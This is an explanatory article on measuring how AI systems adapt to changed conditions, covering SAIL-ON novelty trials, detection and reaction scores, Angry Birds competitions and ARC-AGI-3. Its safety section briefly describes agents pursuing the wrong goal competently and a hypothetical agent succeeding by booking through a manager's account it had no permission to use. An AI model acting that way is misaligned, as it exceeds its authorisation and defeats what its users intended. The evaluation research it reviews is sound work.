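# Measuring adaptivity rather than competence in AI evaluations

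## What adaptivity means and why a fixed test misses it

Developers mostly evaluate an AI system by giving it a fixed list of tasks and reporting the share it gets right. That share measures competence, which is how well the system performs under the conditions its makers prepared it for. Adaptivity is how well and how fast a system recovers its performance after conditions change, or improves where nobody has told it the rules. To measure it, a tester has to change the conditions or withhold the rules, then track the system's performance over time. The methods come from research on game-playing programs, machine learning and the engineering of systems that must survive faults. Since 2025, researchers have also applied them to AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

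### Two agents and one change

Suppose two agents book rail travel for a company, and the rail operator permanently reorganises its booking system and fare rules. A novelty is a lasting change, like this one, that breaks an assumption an agent relied on. Perturbation is a broader term for any disturbance a tester introduces, including a brief one such as a single failed call to the booking system.

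The first agent, the "fast learner", completes 90% of its bookings before the change. Its success rate then falls to 40%, rises linearly to 80% over the next 50 tasks and stays there for 50 more. The "steady agent" completes 70% before the change and 60% throughout the 100 tasks after it. Both agents are invented, and their success rates are averages over many repeated runs.

| | Fast learner | Steady agent |
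|---|---|---|
| Baseline (before the change) | 90% | 70% |
| Drop at the change | 50 points | 10 points |
| Speed of recovery | 40 points in 50 tasks | none |
| Final level | 80% | 60% |
| Average, first 25 tasks after | 50% | 60% |
| Average, first 50 tasks after | 60% | 60% |
| Average, all 100 tasks after | 70% | 60% |

A single test before the change produces only the first row. It ranks the fast learner above the steady agent, and that ranking is right as long as the booking system stays the same.

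A single test after the change is of limited help because its result depends on when it is run. A company that needs only the next 25 bookings should choose the steady agent. Over 50 bookings the two agents tie at 30 successes each, and the fast learner pulls ahead only after that. The adaptation gap, which is the success rate before the change minus the success rate after it on matched tasks, also depends on timing. It is 50 points for one agent and 10 for the other right after the change, but 10 for both at the end.

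The tasks need to be matched because a success rate depends heavily on which tasks go into it. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) imagine an agent that reaches a reward in half of 100 trials. Adding 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent would raise its success rate to about 95% if it passed them all, though it would navigate no better than before. The gap would shrink in the same way if the bookings after the change happened to be easier.

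The table omits detection delay, which is the number of tasks or steps between a change and the system's recognition of it. A success curve shows this delay only indirectly. An agent that stayed at 40% for 20 tasks and then recovered over the next 30 would reach 80% at the same time as the fast learner. The steady agent may never have detected the change.

Real agents show similar patterns. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 current models on 352 tasks in 18 simulated workplaces, with 26 unannounced changes along the way. Each model did the tasks twice, once keeping its notes from task to task and once with the notes wiped. With the notes wiped, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna scored almost the same, averaging 21.94 and 20.83 out of 100. With notes kept, they averaged 74.98 and 54.69. A test that resets the system before every task, as fixed tests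 commonly do, would have missed this 20-point difference.

The size of the initial drop also poorly predicted recovery. Models at first lost 36 points of the advantage their notes had given them when storage locations changed, and 37 points when the set of working tools changed. By the fourth affected task, they had regained practically all of that loss after storage changes but were still 8.7 points short after tool changes. The two kinds of change occurred in different workplaces, so the comparison is only descriptive. Rankings on detection and recovery also differed. GPT-6 Astra ranked second on how early its notes became fully correct again after a change, but tenth on how much of the change it had recorded after the first affected task.

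### Robustness and recovery

An agent can handle a change well by being robust, so that the change hardly affects its performance, or by recovering after its performance drops. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) measures robustness and resilience separately for software that helps operators relieve overloaded power lines. The paper's main robustness measure is the reward an agent loses when its input data are corrupted, compared with an undisturbed run. For resilience, a broader notion that includes recovery, it measures how large the loss gets and how long it lasts.

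A final score cannot separate the two because it records only where performance ended up. Imagine a third agent that booked correctly 80% of the time before the change and continued to do so after it. At the hundredth task it has the same score as the fast learner, but by then the fast learner has failed about ten more bookings. Those extra failures are a nuisance in rail travel and would be more serious in a hospital pharmacy.

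A flat curve is ambiguous too. *Resilience in Trustworthy Wireless Systems* (2026) calls a system robust if it withstands a disturbance without changing its decisions or settings, and adaptable if it changes them. An agent that works out the new booking system's rules and finishes the booking within one task will look robust on a plot of success rates, even though it adapted very quickly. To tell the difference, a tester has to look at what the agent did. Tjhay and colleagues do something similar when they count how often corrupted data lead the agent to a different action.

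In one of their tests, random faults in the grid measurements last half an hour on average and then clear up. If performance recovers after such a fault, it may be only because the fault has ended. A novelty doesn't clear up by itself, so a sustained rise in performance after one is much better evidence that the agent has learned something.

The vocabulary is not settled, which will confuse anyone reading across fields. "Robustness" in particular sometimes includes recovery and sometimes means only coping with new examples of a familiar task.

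### Where the idea comes from

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues argued in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that research on testing general-purpose systems had mostly ignored their distinguishing feature, that they change over time. Most proposals since the Turing test, they noted, measure a system at one point in time. In their notation, performance depends on the task, the system and the system's knowledge, and that knowledge depends on what the system has encountered between a starting time and now. A fixed test holds the knowledge constant. The researchers wanted tests that let it vary and that record how fast a system learns, how much new knowledge it needs to reach a given level, what it retains, and whether learning one task helps or harms performance on another.

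Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, reached a similar place from a different worry. Skill at a task, he argued, says little about the system that has it, because developers can "buy" skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

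and the total is an average over tasks, weighted by how much one values each. Priors are the information about the task that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant and new information it receives while learning, so noise and repetition do not count. If a quick learner takes all it needs from the first ten steps of a course, Chollet charges it for ten, and he charges a slow learner that needs a hundred for the full hundred.

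Generalization difficulty is the distance between what was enough in training and what is needed for the test. Chollet defines it by comparing the shortest computer program that performs perfectly in training with the shortest one that does well enough on the test. The difficulty is the share of the second program that someone given the first would still have to write. If the training program already passes the test, that share is zero and the task contributes nothing, however high the score. A refinement also accounts for what the developers built in. Nobody can compute shortest programs in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them.

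If the makers of the fast-learning rail agent had trained it on thousands of reorganised booking systems, including this one, its climb from 40% to 80% would be largely recall. Chollet proposes testing systems on tasks that neither they nor their developers have seen. He built ARC, a collection of puzzles, on this principle, and the interactive test ARC-AGI-3 grew out of it.

Not everyone accepts the definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence. That weaker claim is enough for measuring adaptivity.

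*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) turned the general idea into a problem statement. An agent has the expertise to perform acceptably in a range of settings, but sudden, unannounced changes in its environment have made it perform worse. From limited experience of that environment, it must find out when the changes occurred and what revised expertise will restore acceptable performance. Langley's example is an underwater vehicle built for shallow coastal water that strays into a region of strong currents, distorted sonar and unfamiliar kelp. To cope, the vehicle needs one part to act, another to compare observations with expectations, a third to diagnose what has gone wrong and a fourth to repair the faulty knowledge. Langley drew on a research program of the US defense agency DARPA that was about to fund work on this problem.

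He also proposed plotting performance over time with the changes marked, which gives a scalloped line of falls and recoveries much like the fast learner's. Testers should introduce changes at random moments so that agents cannot anticipate them, but then the falls do not line up when testers average over runs. Stretching the runs to align the falls would destroy the information about speed. As one solution, Langley suggested separately measuring how long an agent takes to detect a change and how fast it improves afterward.

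One of his hypotheses was that changes affecting everything would hurt agents more than local changes, but that agents would recover from them faster, because a change that breaks many things gives more evidence of what broke. If that is right, the drop and recovery in such curves are not independent. The fast learner may have learned quickly partly because it failed so often, and the steady agent may have had little evidence to learn from because it failed only a little more than usual.

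More recently, in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (February 2026) go further and make speed of learning the main measure for the whole field. They want to replace "artificial general intelligence" as the goal of research with a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. Part of their argument is that a definition based on what a system can do needs an endless and growing list of tests, whereas a definition based on learning has one obvious metric, the time needed to pick up a new task. They acknowledge that Chollet's definition is the closest to theirs, but they object to calling such intelligence general and to using human performance as the benchmark. They leave open what makes a task useful.

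Speed alone is a less reliable measure than this suggests, because it has no meaning until someone sets the level to reach. If the rail company needs 60% of bookings to succeed, the steady agent qualifies immediately and the fast learner qualifies after 25 tasks. If it needs 75%, the fast learner qualifies after 44 tasks and the steady agent never does. Chollet anticipated this problem and required that systems be compared at a fixed skill threshold they can all reach.

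*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (May 2026), a second, book-length proposal, also puts adaptivity ahead of scale and generality. It defines adaptivity as a system's capacity to reconfigure itself without further human intervention, and equates progress with eliminating the settings that humans choose by hand. It concedes that its metric is crude and that developers could game it by hiding such settings in constants fixed during training.

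### What speaks for fixed tests

Fixed tests are still useful. They are cheap to run many times, the same for everyone, and repeatable by other laboratories. Chollet acknowledges these advantages and adds that task-specific performance is the right measure when the task as specified is all one wants from the system. Bieger and colleagues say much the same of settings where the variation is known or under control. For example, a company whose rail operator never changes anything should buy the agent with 90%.

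Adaptivity trials require more testing than fixed tests do. Langley recommended averaging over tens of runs, and 30 runs through just the 100 tasks after the change come to 3,000 bookings per agent. Also, once developers know what the change will be, they can prepare for it, and the trial becomes a fixed test.

A stronger argument is that competence may predict a good part of how a system performs after a change. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of many image-recognition models on familiar data with their accuracy on data from shifted sources, such as satellite pictures and wildlife cameras. The two correlated strongly across model types, training-set sizes and training times. This suggests that cases like the rail agents, where the system that was better before the change is worse just after it, should be unusual. The correlation was weaker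 for some shifts, including certain artificial image distortions and a set of tissue slides. The models had also finished learning, so the results apply to the drop in performance after a change but not to the recovery.

The results of Huang and colleagues fit a middle position, in which competence is a reasonable first guess about performance after a change but a bad one for some systems. Gemini-4-Argon ranked first both on average score across all tasks and on the tasks where a change first took effect. GPT-6 Astra ranked second on the overall average but ninth on the first affected tasks.

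### The link to safety, and the doubt about it

Adaptivity scores matter for safety because systems in use meet conditions that nobody tested. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. Even if testers cannot list the situations in advance, they can find out how a system behaves when it meets an unlisted one. Bieger and colleagues hoped for systems that notice when things go wrong and then ask for help, retreat to a safer situation or gather information before going on. An agent that keeps following outdated rules because it never noticed the change is a hazard, and measuring detection delay would expose it.

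One concern about adaptivity is that it serves whatever goal the system pursues, intended or not. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes game-playing agents that were rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the end of the level during training. When the experimenters moved it, the agents still dodged every obstacle but ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had kept their abilities but were not pursuing the intended goal. The paper suggests that this may be worse than incompetence, since a capable agent with the wrong goal can reach states that an incompetent one would not. *Institutional AI* (2026) still treats these experiments as the most direct evidence for the problem. They involved small agents in simple games, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is among today's systems.

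Better adaptation could even make matters worse if a system has the wrong goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a model of how the world works and a model of what is worth achieving. Improving the world model should reduce blunders in unfamiliar conditions, but if the model of what is worth achieving is wrong, it also lets the system pursue the wrong thing more competently. Bieger and colleagues had asked for a general system that adapts its behaviour to new situations while keeping the core of its values. A success curve can show whether the behaviour adapts, but not whether those values stay the same.

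Chollet noted in passing that behaviour that seeks out the unfamiliar may speed up learning but also be more dangerous. A task scored as a success may also have gone wrong in ways the score ignores. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, cautions that an agent may complete its task by taking harmful actions or breaking operational constraints. The fast learner could have climbed back to 80% by booking through a manager's account that it had no permission to use, and its curve would look the same.

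## Running a novelty trial: the game competitions and their scores

The DARPA program that Langley drew on was SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). It ran from 2019 to 2023 and produced a step-by-step procedure and a set of scores for testing how AI systems handle novelty. DARPA's web page *SAIL-ON* contrasts Go and chess, where AI has beaten champions, with the conditions troops face, such as fluctuating weather, unfamiliar terrain and an adversary's surprise actions.

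In the program described in *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), ten teams built agents and six built tests. Most of the tests were games, including Angry Birds, Monopoly, a version of Minecraft, the shooting game ViZDoom and CartPole, in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart. Others required agents to recognise images or human activities. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three of these domains and in a separate military one.

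### Choosing the novelty

The eight types emerged from several revisions. Holder and colleagues illustrate them with chess:

| Type | What changes | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things that do not act on their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other players | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other players behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
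| Relations | Fixed arrangements between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | What happens when things meet | Capturing a piece also costs the agent a piece |
| Environment | Rules that apply to everything | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What other players are trying to achieve | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
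| Events | Sequences that no player directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The type of a novelty is a poor guide to how much it matters. A chess program that ignores the opponent's clock can play as before when the opponent slows down. But if the agent also loses a piece whenever it captures one, most of what it has learned about exchanges is wrong.

Whether a change counts as a novelty at all depends on the agent and its task. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, define a new state of the world w′ as novel for an agent if

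min D(w, w′) > δ

The minimum is taken over every state w the agent has met so far. D measures how dissimilar two states are for the purposes of the task, and δ is the largest dissimilarity at which two states still count as the same. In the railway example, an agent that books by emailing a human clerk might never meet the reorganised booking system, so the change would not be a novelty for that agent.

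The framework also distinguishes what changes in the world from what the agent can observe and what it registers. Boult and colleagues call a novelty "imperceptible" if it makes no relevant difference to the agent's observations, and "ignored" if the agent does not register it. In a "faux" novelty, the world is unchanged but looks new to the agent, for instance because of a transmission error.

Ignoring a novelty can be harmless, as their CartPole experiment showed. They used a near-optimal agent that chooses each push by simulating its effect one step ahead, with fixed values for gravity, pole length and other physical quantities. They then changed the environment's values without updating the agent's. Over a wide range, changes to gravity, pole length and pushing force barely affected how well the agent balanced the pole, even though its simulations were now wrong. Adding a horizontal force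 on the cart did make the agent balance worse, and more so as the force increased, because it changes which way the agent should push.

A tester who had chosen gravity as the novelty would have seen excellent performance from an agent that had not adapted. Testers can avoid this by trying each novelty on a baseline agent, a competent system with no special means of adapting. If the baseline agent performs as well as it did without the novelty, the novelty cannot measure adaptation, at least not as recovery from a loss in performance.

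Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built this requirement into the tasks in *NovPhy*. The tasks use Angry Birds, a game in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs, which often shelter behind blocks. Every task with a novelty had to be impossible to solve while avoiding the novelty's effects, and its solution had to differ from that of a matching ordinary task. This made detecting the novelty trivial, because an agent only had to notice that its usual shot no longer worked. Gamage and colleagues therefore suggest testing detection separately, on tasks where the old solution still works.

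### Running the trial

SAIL-ON kept the people who designed the agents apart from the people who tested them. Previously the two had often been the same, Holder and colleagues write, so the novelties were not really unanticipated. SAIL-ON's designers knew the eight types but not the particular novelties their agents would meet. Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out the protocol, which goes roughly as follows:

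1. The designers train their agent on ordinary instances of the task, such as standard levels of a game.
2. The trial opens with more ordinary instances. The agent gets one attempt at each, in a fixed order, and does not know how many there will be.
3. Without notice, the evaluators switch to instances that contain the novelty. Every later instance in the trial contains it too.
4. After each instance, the evaluators record the agent's score on the task and the probability it reports that a change has occurred. A probability above a set threshold counts as an alarm.
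5. At the end of the trial, the evaluators reset the agent to its initial state. They then run further trials, varying the number of ordinary instances so that the switch stays unpredictable.
6. The evaluators put the baseline agent through the same trials.

Without the reset, the agent would start its second trial with what it had learned from the first, and an average over trials would mix first encounters with later ones.

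The evaluators can also tell the agent when the novelty arrives. DARPA's *Program Metrics*, part of the program's technical documentation, provides for trials with and without this notice. Comparing them shows how much of a slow recovery comes from slow detection.

The procedure also works outside games. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues applied it to software that identifies a resident's activities from motion, door, light and temperature sensors. Each trial lasted 200 simulated days, and the novelty began at a random point between days 30 and 50. In one novelty, visitors came to the home, and in another, the sensors in one room stopped working. The "goals" novelty imitated older residents who pretended to go out more often to please a caregiver who wanted them to take walks.

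In the smart-home study, the firewall evidently kept the designers from learning which changes the evaluators planned. The designers had prepared their system, OTACON, for new kinds of activity, but the evaluators never introduced any. The study also addressed part of Langley's alignment problem by lining up the performance curves at the point of change before averaging them. Recoveries that start at different times still blur together in the average.

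Holder and colleagues consider this separation essential, but they acknowledge that hiding the novelties and the methods for generating them makes it hard for peer reviewers to verify the results.

### Scoring detection

SAIL-ON used three main scores for detection:

- **Correctly detected trials:** the share of all trials in which the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it.
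- **False-alarm trials:** the share of all trials in which the agent raises at least one alarm before the change.
- **Detection delay:** the average number of novel instances that pass before the first alarm, counting only correctly detected trials.

Pinto and colleagues measure the delay by counting only the instances the agent missed, so the best possible value is 0. Gamage and colleagues also count the instance on which the agent raises the alarm, which makes their values one higher and their best value 1.

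An agent can score well on accuracy and F1 without detecting anything. Accuracy is the share of instances that the agent correctly labels as ordinary or novel. F1 combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of novel instances that it flags. Suppose a trial has 15 ordinary instances followed by 100 novel ones, and an agent announces a change at the first instance and never withdraws the claim. It labels 100 of the 115 instances correctly, for an accuracy of 87%, and its F1 score is 0.93 out of 1.

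Pinto and colleagues found milder versions of this in an experiment with two Angry Birds agents, A and B, which their developers had designed to handle novelty. The experiment covered 18 novelties with 50 trials each. A trial had 10 to 20 ordinary games and then 100 novel ones, which comes to about 100,000 games per agent. These are some of the detection results:

| Agent and novelty | Accuracy | F1 | Correctly detected | False-alarm trials | Delay (games) |
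|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, novelty 16 | 0.19 | undefined | 0% | 12% | none |
| B, novelty 8 | 0.14 | undefined | 54% | 0% | 52.9 |
| A, novelty 18 | 0.35 | undefined | 44% | 4% | 31.6 |
| B, novelty 7 | 0.35 | undefined | 74% | 2% | 39.2 |
| A, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 84% | 16% | 8.8 |
| B, novelty 15 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 100% | 0% | 8.3 |

Agent A had higher accuracy on novelty 16 than Agent B had on novelty 8, even though A never correctly detected novelty 16. A raised alarms in only 12% of the trials, always before the change, and those alarms counted as correct labels once the change came. B never raised a false alarm and correctly detected novelty 8 in just over half of the trials, though it took about 53 novel games on average.

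On novelty 15 the two agents have the same accuracy and F1, but A raised a false alarm in about one trial in six and B raised none. F1 can also be undefined, because if an agent raises no alarm in a trial, the share of its alarms that are right is zero divided by zero. One such trial leaves the average undefined.

Other standard measures can mislead too. *NovelCraft* (Feeney et al., 2023) compared detection methods in a Minecraft-like game. Those with the best "area under the curve" scores, which summarise performance over all possible alarm thresholds, could do worse than simpler methods when avoiding false alarms mattered most.

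The program's three scores have to be read together, because an agent could improve its share of correct detections by waiting a long time before raising any alarm, which would lengthen its delay. The smart-home study further penalized waiting. Its system learned whether its classifications were correct only after it had reported a novelty, so an agent that stalled would have had no feedback to learn from.

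### Scoring reaction

For reaction, meaning how well the agent performs the task once the novelty has arrived, the program compared the agent with the baseline agent. In the version that Holder and colleagues give, novelty reaction performance is

agent's performance after the change ÷ baseline agent's performance before it

and performance task improvement is

agent's performance after the change ÷ (agent's performance after it + baseline agent's performance after it)

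Evaluators compute the improvement score over all the novel instances (overall), the first tenth (initial) and the last tenth (asymptotic). A value of 0.5 means that the agent did exactly as well as the baseline agent. Pinto and colleagues proposed a double-ended score, which compares the agent with itself:

agent's performance at the end ÷ (agent's performance just after the change + agent's performance at the end)

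Here 0.5 means that the agent did no better at the end than at the start.

The two railway agents can serve as an example, with the steady agent as the baseline. The fast learner averaged 44% over its first ten tasks after the change, 70% over all hundred and 80% over the last ten. The steady agent fell from 70% to 60% and stayed there.

| Score | Calculation | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reaction performance | 70 / 70 | 1.00 |
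| Overall improvement | 70 / (70 + 60) | 0.54 |
| Initial improvement | 44 / (44 + 60) | 0.42 |
| Asymptotic improvement | 80 / (80 + 60) | 0.57 |
| Double-ended score | 80 / (44 + 80) | 0.65 |

The fast learner's reaction performance of 1.00 means that it matched what a weaker agent achieved before the change. The fast learner itself had completed 90% of its bookings before the change, so it had not fully recovered. Against its own earlier performance, the ratio would be 70/90, or 0.78. An agent that booked correctly 70% of the time throughout the trial would also score 1.00.

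Overall improvement depends on the length of the trial, just as the choice between the two agents depended on the number of bookings. The fast learner would have scored 0.45 after 25 novel tasks, 0.50 after 50 and 0.57 after 1,000, so a tester can affect which agent wins by choosing the trial's length.

Initial improvement reflects the early failures but doesn't show whether the agent is learning. The asymptotic version measures the agent's final performance and leaves out the failures on the way. It also mixes adaptivity with competence. The same formula applied before the change gives the fast learner 90/(90 + 70), or 0.56, so it already had almost all of the advantage over the steady agent that its final score of 0.57 reflects. The program's designers expected a novelty-handling agent to do at least as well as the baseline agent before the change, which allows such a head start. Reporting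 the ratio from before the change next to the later ones would show it.

The double-ended score is the only one of the five that measures change within the agent, but it doesn't measure how well the agent performs overall. An agent that climbed from 4% to 8% would score 0.67, slightly more than the fast learner. As Pinto and colleagues point out, a score of 0.50 is ambiguous because the agent may have failed to adapt or may have adapted at once. The steady agent and an agent whose performance never dropped would both score 0.50.

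The program's documents give different formulas, so published numbers may not be comparable without checking which ones the researchers used. Pinto and colleagues put the agent's own performance into the denominator of reaction performance as well, so the fast learner's 1.00 becomes 70/(70 + 70), or 0.50. DARPA computes reaction performance from only the last 100 instances of a trial, and defines asymptotic improvement as the agent's performance divided by the baseline agent's. For the last ten tasks, that gives 80/60, or 1.33, instead of 0.57.

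### A harmful novelty

A novelty that makes the task harder for every agent shows most clearly why several scores are needed. Pinto and colleagues call a novelty a hazard if even the best agents cannot do as well after it as the baseline agent did before it. Novelty 15 in their experiment was a hazard. Their baseline was the average performance of three agents from earlier Angry Birds competitions, since no single agent was clearly the best.

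On this novelty, Agent B scored 0.12 for reaction performance in the version of the formula used here, where 0.5 means matching the baseline agents' earlier level. It was earning roughly a seventh of what the baseline agents had earned in ordinary games. But its asymptotic improvement was 0.74, meaning it scored nearly three times as much as the baseline agents on the same novel games, because their performance had fallen much further.

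Pinto and colleagues conclude that B had adapted, but their other scores leave this uncertain. B's double-ended score was about 0.50, so it did no better in the last ten novel games than in the first ten. On average, B played more than eight novel games before raising its alarm, so most of the first ten were over before it reported a change. The more likely explanation is that B's way of playing happened to suit the novelty, though these scores cannot rule out that it adjusted before its confidence passed the alarm threshold.

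Agent A correctly detected the same novelty in 84% of the trials, after about nine games, but scored 0.00 on all three reaction measures.

Some novelties instead make higher scores possible. On one of these "bonus" novelties, number 14, Agent B's reaction performance was 0.48, slightly below the baseline's earlier level, while its asymptotic improvement was 0.65. Reaction performance alone is therefore not enough to rank agents across different novelties.

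### The 2021 competition

An annual Angry Birds competition for AI agents added a novelty track in 2021. Xue, Pinto and colleagues, in *Science Birds Novelty*, describe the rules and the results. The organisers prepared six novelties that the entrants did not know about:

- an egg-shaped object that cost 10,000 points when hit
- a new bird that could slide along the ground
- pigs that had turned red
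- a stronger launch for red birds
- a game flipped upside down
- a picture with swapped colour channels

Each novelty had ten trials, each with up to 10 ordinary games followed by 40 novel ones. Another ten trials had no novelty. Each agent played about 3,500 games in all.

The winner was the agent with the most points from solved games that contained a novelty. A separate prize went to the agent that was best at detecting novelty. The detection score was the share of trials with a correct detection multiplied by the number of novel games remaining when the agent reported the novelty, so the maximum was 39.

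| Agent | Correctly detected trials | Novel games needed | Detection score | Game points (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIMARRON | 67% | 3.23 | 24.52 | 49.7 |
| Dongqing 1 | 67% | 3.13 | 24.58 | 41.2 |
| HYDRA | 83% | 9.86 | 25.12 | 37.8 |
| BamBirds | 6% | 1 | 2.44 | 36.2 |
| OpenMIND | 68% | 1.49 | 26.32 | 28.4 |
| Shiro | 5% | 1 | 1.95 | 19.5 |

OpenMIND was the best detector but came fifth on points. It earned the maximum detection score of 39 for the upside-down game and the swapped colours combined, by raising its alarm at the first novel game in every trial. Its points for those games were the second lowest of the six. BamBirds detected almost nothing but scored the most points on the two novelties that introduced new objects. Evaluators compute detection delay only over correctly detected trials, so an agent that nearly always misses the novelty can still have a perfect delay,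 as the "1" in BamBirds' row shows.

These results are weaker evidence about adaptivity than they look, because the points total includes no comparison with ordinary games or a baseline agent. A strong player whose score drops slightly after a novelty can still outscore a weak player that adapts completely, and BamBirds had won the previous standard competition, in 2019. The points measure competence after a change, which a user would care about, but not how much of that competence came from adapting.

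### People, older agents and current models

Gamage and colleagues also compared agents with people. They created 40 combinations by applying one novelty of each of the eight types to five physical situations, such as rolling or sliding an object into a pig. In each trial, 47 volunteers, some of whom had never played Angry Birds, played one to four ordinary tasks and then four novel ones. They correctly detected the novelty in 96% of the trials and needed 1.07 novel tasks on average. DataLab, a former competition winner, was the best overall among the agents that had to detect novelties for themselves. Its correct detection rate ranged from 27% to 65%, depending on the novelty.

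People sometimes handled the changes far better than the agents did. When the researchers moved the slingshot to the other side of the screen, people passed 97% of their last two tasks and all 11 agents failed every time. When they inverted gravity, people passed 92%, and the most successful agent, which shot at random, passed 3%. The agents designed to adapt failed because they aimed with a supplied trajectory planner that assumed the game was unchanged. They had no way of correcting the planner, and learning elsewhere in the system couldn't make up for its errors.

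Two agents did beat people on one novelty, in which round wooden objects became magnetic. The researchers ran one of these agents in three versions, which helps isolate the effect of how it learned. The version that had stopped learning passed 10% of the later tasks, the one that kept learning in the ordinary way passed 24%, and the one with an added module for adapting to novelty passed 75%. People passed 69%. The comparison with people favours the agents, because they had 40 novel tasks where people had four, and the researchers told them when the novelty began. After four novel tasks, the agents were still behind people.

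These results are now mainly of historical interest because the agents were small programs made for a single game. Nobody appears to have put current language models through the same trials. The nearest published test is *DeepPHY* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, August 2025), in which 17 models that handle both images and text played Angry Birds. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 41% of the levels, compared with 65% for people who were not experts. The rules never changed during the test, so it measured competence, and newer models have since replaced all 17. More recent work has used novelty trials in other settings, including *When Successful Strategies Fail*, which applies them to command-line agents.

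### Whether an agent needs to know what changed

Holder and colleagues report that in SAIL-ON, how well agents reacted to novelty did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it. Some agents were robust without adapting, because their approach did not rely on the details that the novelty altered. In the program's last phase, agents also had to characterise each novelty in terms of the eight types, but this ability did not significantly improve their adaptation. Langley's design for an adaptive agent, in which diagnosis comes before repair, suggests instead that good detection and diagnosis should lead to good recovery.

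In the NovPhy experiment, one novelty strengthened an upward air current. In the simplest situation, this called for only a small correction of the aim, and whether human participants noticed the novelty made no difference to how well they did. In some other combinations of novelty and situation, participants who took longer to detect the novelty tended to do worse.

A recent test of language models suggests the opposite. In *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a series of decisions in fields such as finance and healthcare, each with four possible actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determined which action was best, and the model could investigate the rule by testing cases it designed. Partway through, the researchers replaced one factor in the rule and reversed the effect of another without telling the model. The main score, calibrated accuracy,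 gives partial credit for nearly optimal choices and averages zero for random ones.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with 67%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 62%. The researchers also asked the models about the rule before and after it changed and scored how well their answers captured the difference. The top four models ranked in the same order on this measure and on calibrated accuracy. The number of cases a model tried was a poorer guide to its rank, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tried the most and came third.

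The disagreement with SAIL-ON probably comes from differences between the tasks. In Angry Birds, an agent can try different shots until one works and never find out why. One of the NovPhy agents did this with some success. In the test by Wang and colleagues, each case is different and an agent can reliably choose the best action only if it knows the rule, so an agent with a wrong idea of the rule will keep making mistakes.

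A ranking of eight models also cannot show that recognising the change caused the better decisions, because a more capable model would probably do better at both. Much of the difficulty was unrelated to the change. When the researchers left the rule fixed, calibrated accuracy rose by only about 6 points on average, and GPT-6 Sol's hardly moved. Its 62% therefore mostly measures how well it discovers hidden rules, whether or not they change.

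### Setting the difficulty

Testers would like to rank novelties by difficulty in advance, so that scores from different trials are comparable. SAIL-ON did not find a general way to do this. Holder and colleagues conclude that no clear set of variables determines a task's difficulty beforehand, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent.

The smart-home study graded its novelties by the size of the change, such as one, two or three visitors, to reflect how hard they would be to adapt to. Holder and colleagues warn that the harder novelties tended to be easier to detect because performance fell more sharply. A single difficulty rating would therefore be wrong about either detection or adaptation. The Angry Birds results fit their warning. Agent B detected the harmful novelty 15 in every trial, after about eight games. It detected novelty 1, which left the best achievable score about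 the same, in only 60% of the trials and after about 44 games.

Prediction may be possible for narrower questions, such as how hard a novelty is to detect. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposes a way to calculate this for Angry Birds before anyone plays, and checks the method against a study with human players. Boult and colleagues also expect problems when a change is large in the world but small in what the agent can observe, or the reverse.

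For adaptation, testers still have to measure difficulty after the fact, by how far the baseline agent's score falls, so the result depends on which agent they use. If the baseline is the steady railway agent, the reorganised booking system is a mild novelty that lowers the score by 10 points. If the baseline were a version of the fast learner that could no longer learn, the same novelty would lower the score by 50.

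## Scoring how fast a system learns unstated rules

A novelty trial starts from a task the agent already knows. Testers can instead put a system into a game it has never seen, without telling it the rules or the goal. The system has no earlier performance to recover, so testers need another way to measure how fast it learns. The best-known test of this kind, ARC-AGI-3, counts the actions a system takes to complete a new game and compares that count with the number people needed. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026.

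### What the player sees

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games. 25 are public, and the private ones are split evenly between testing commercial models and a competition. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, then presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or selects a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

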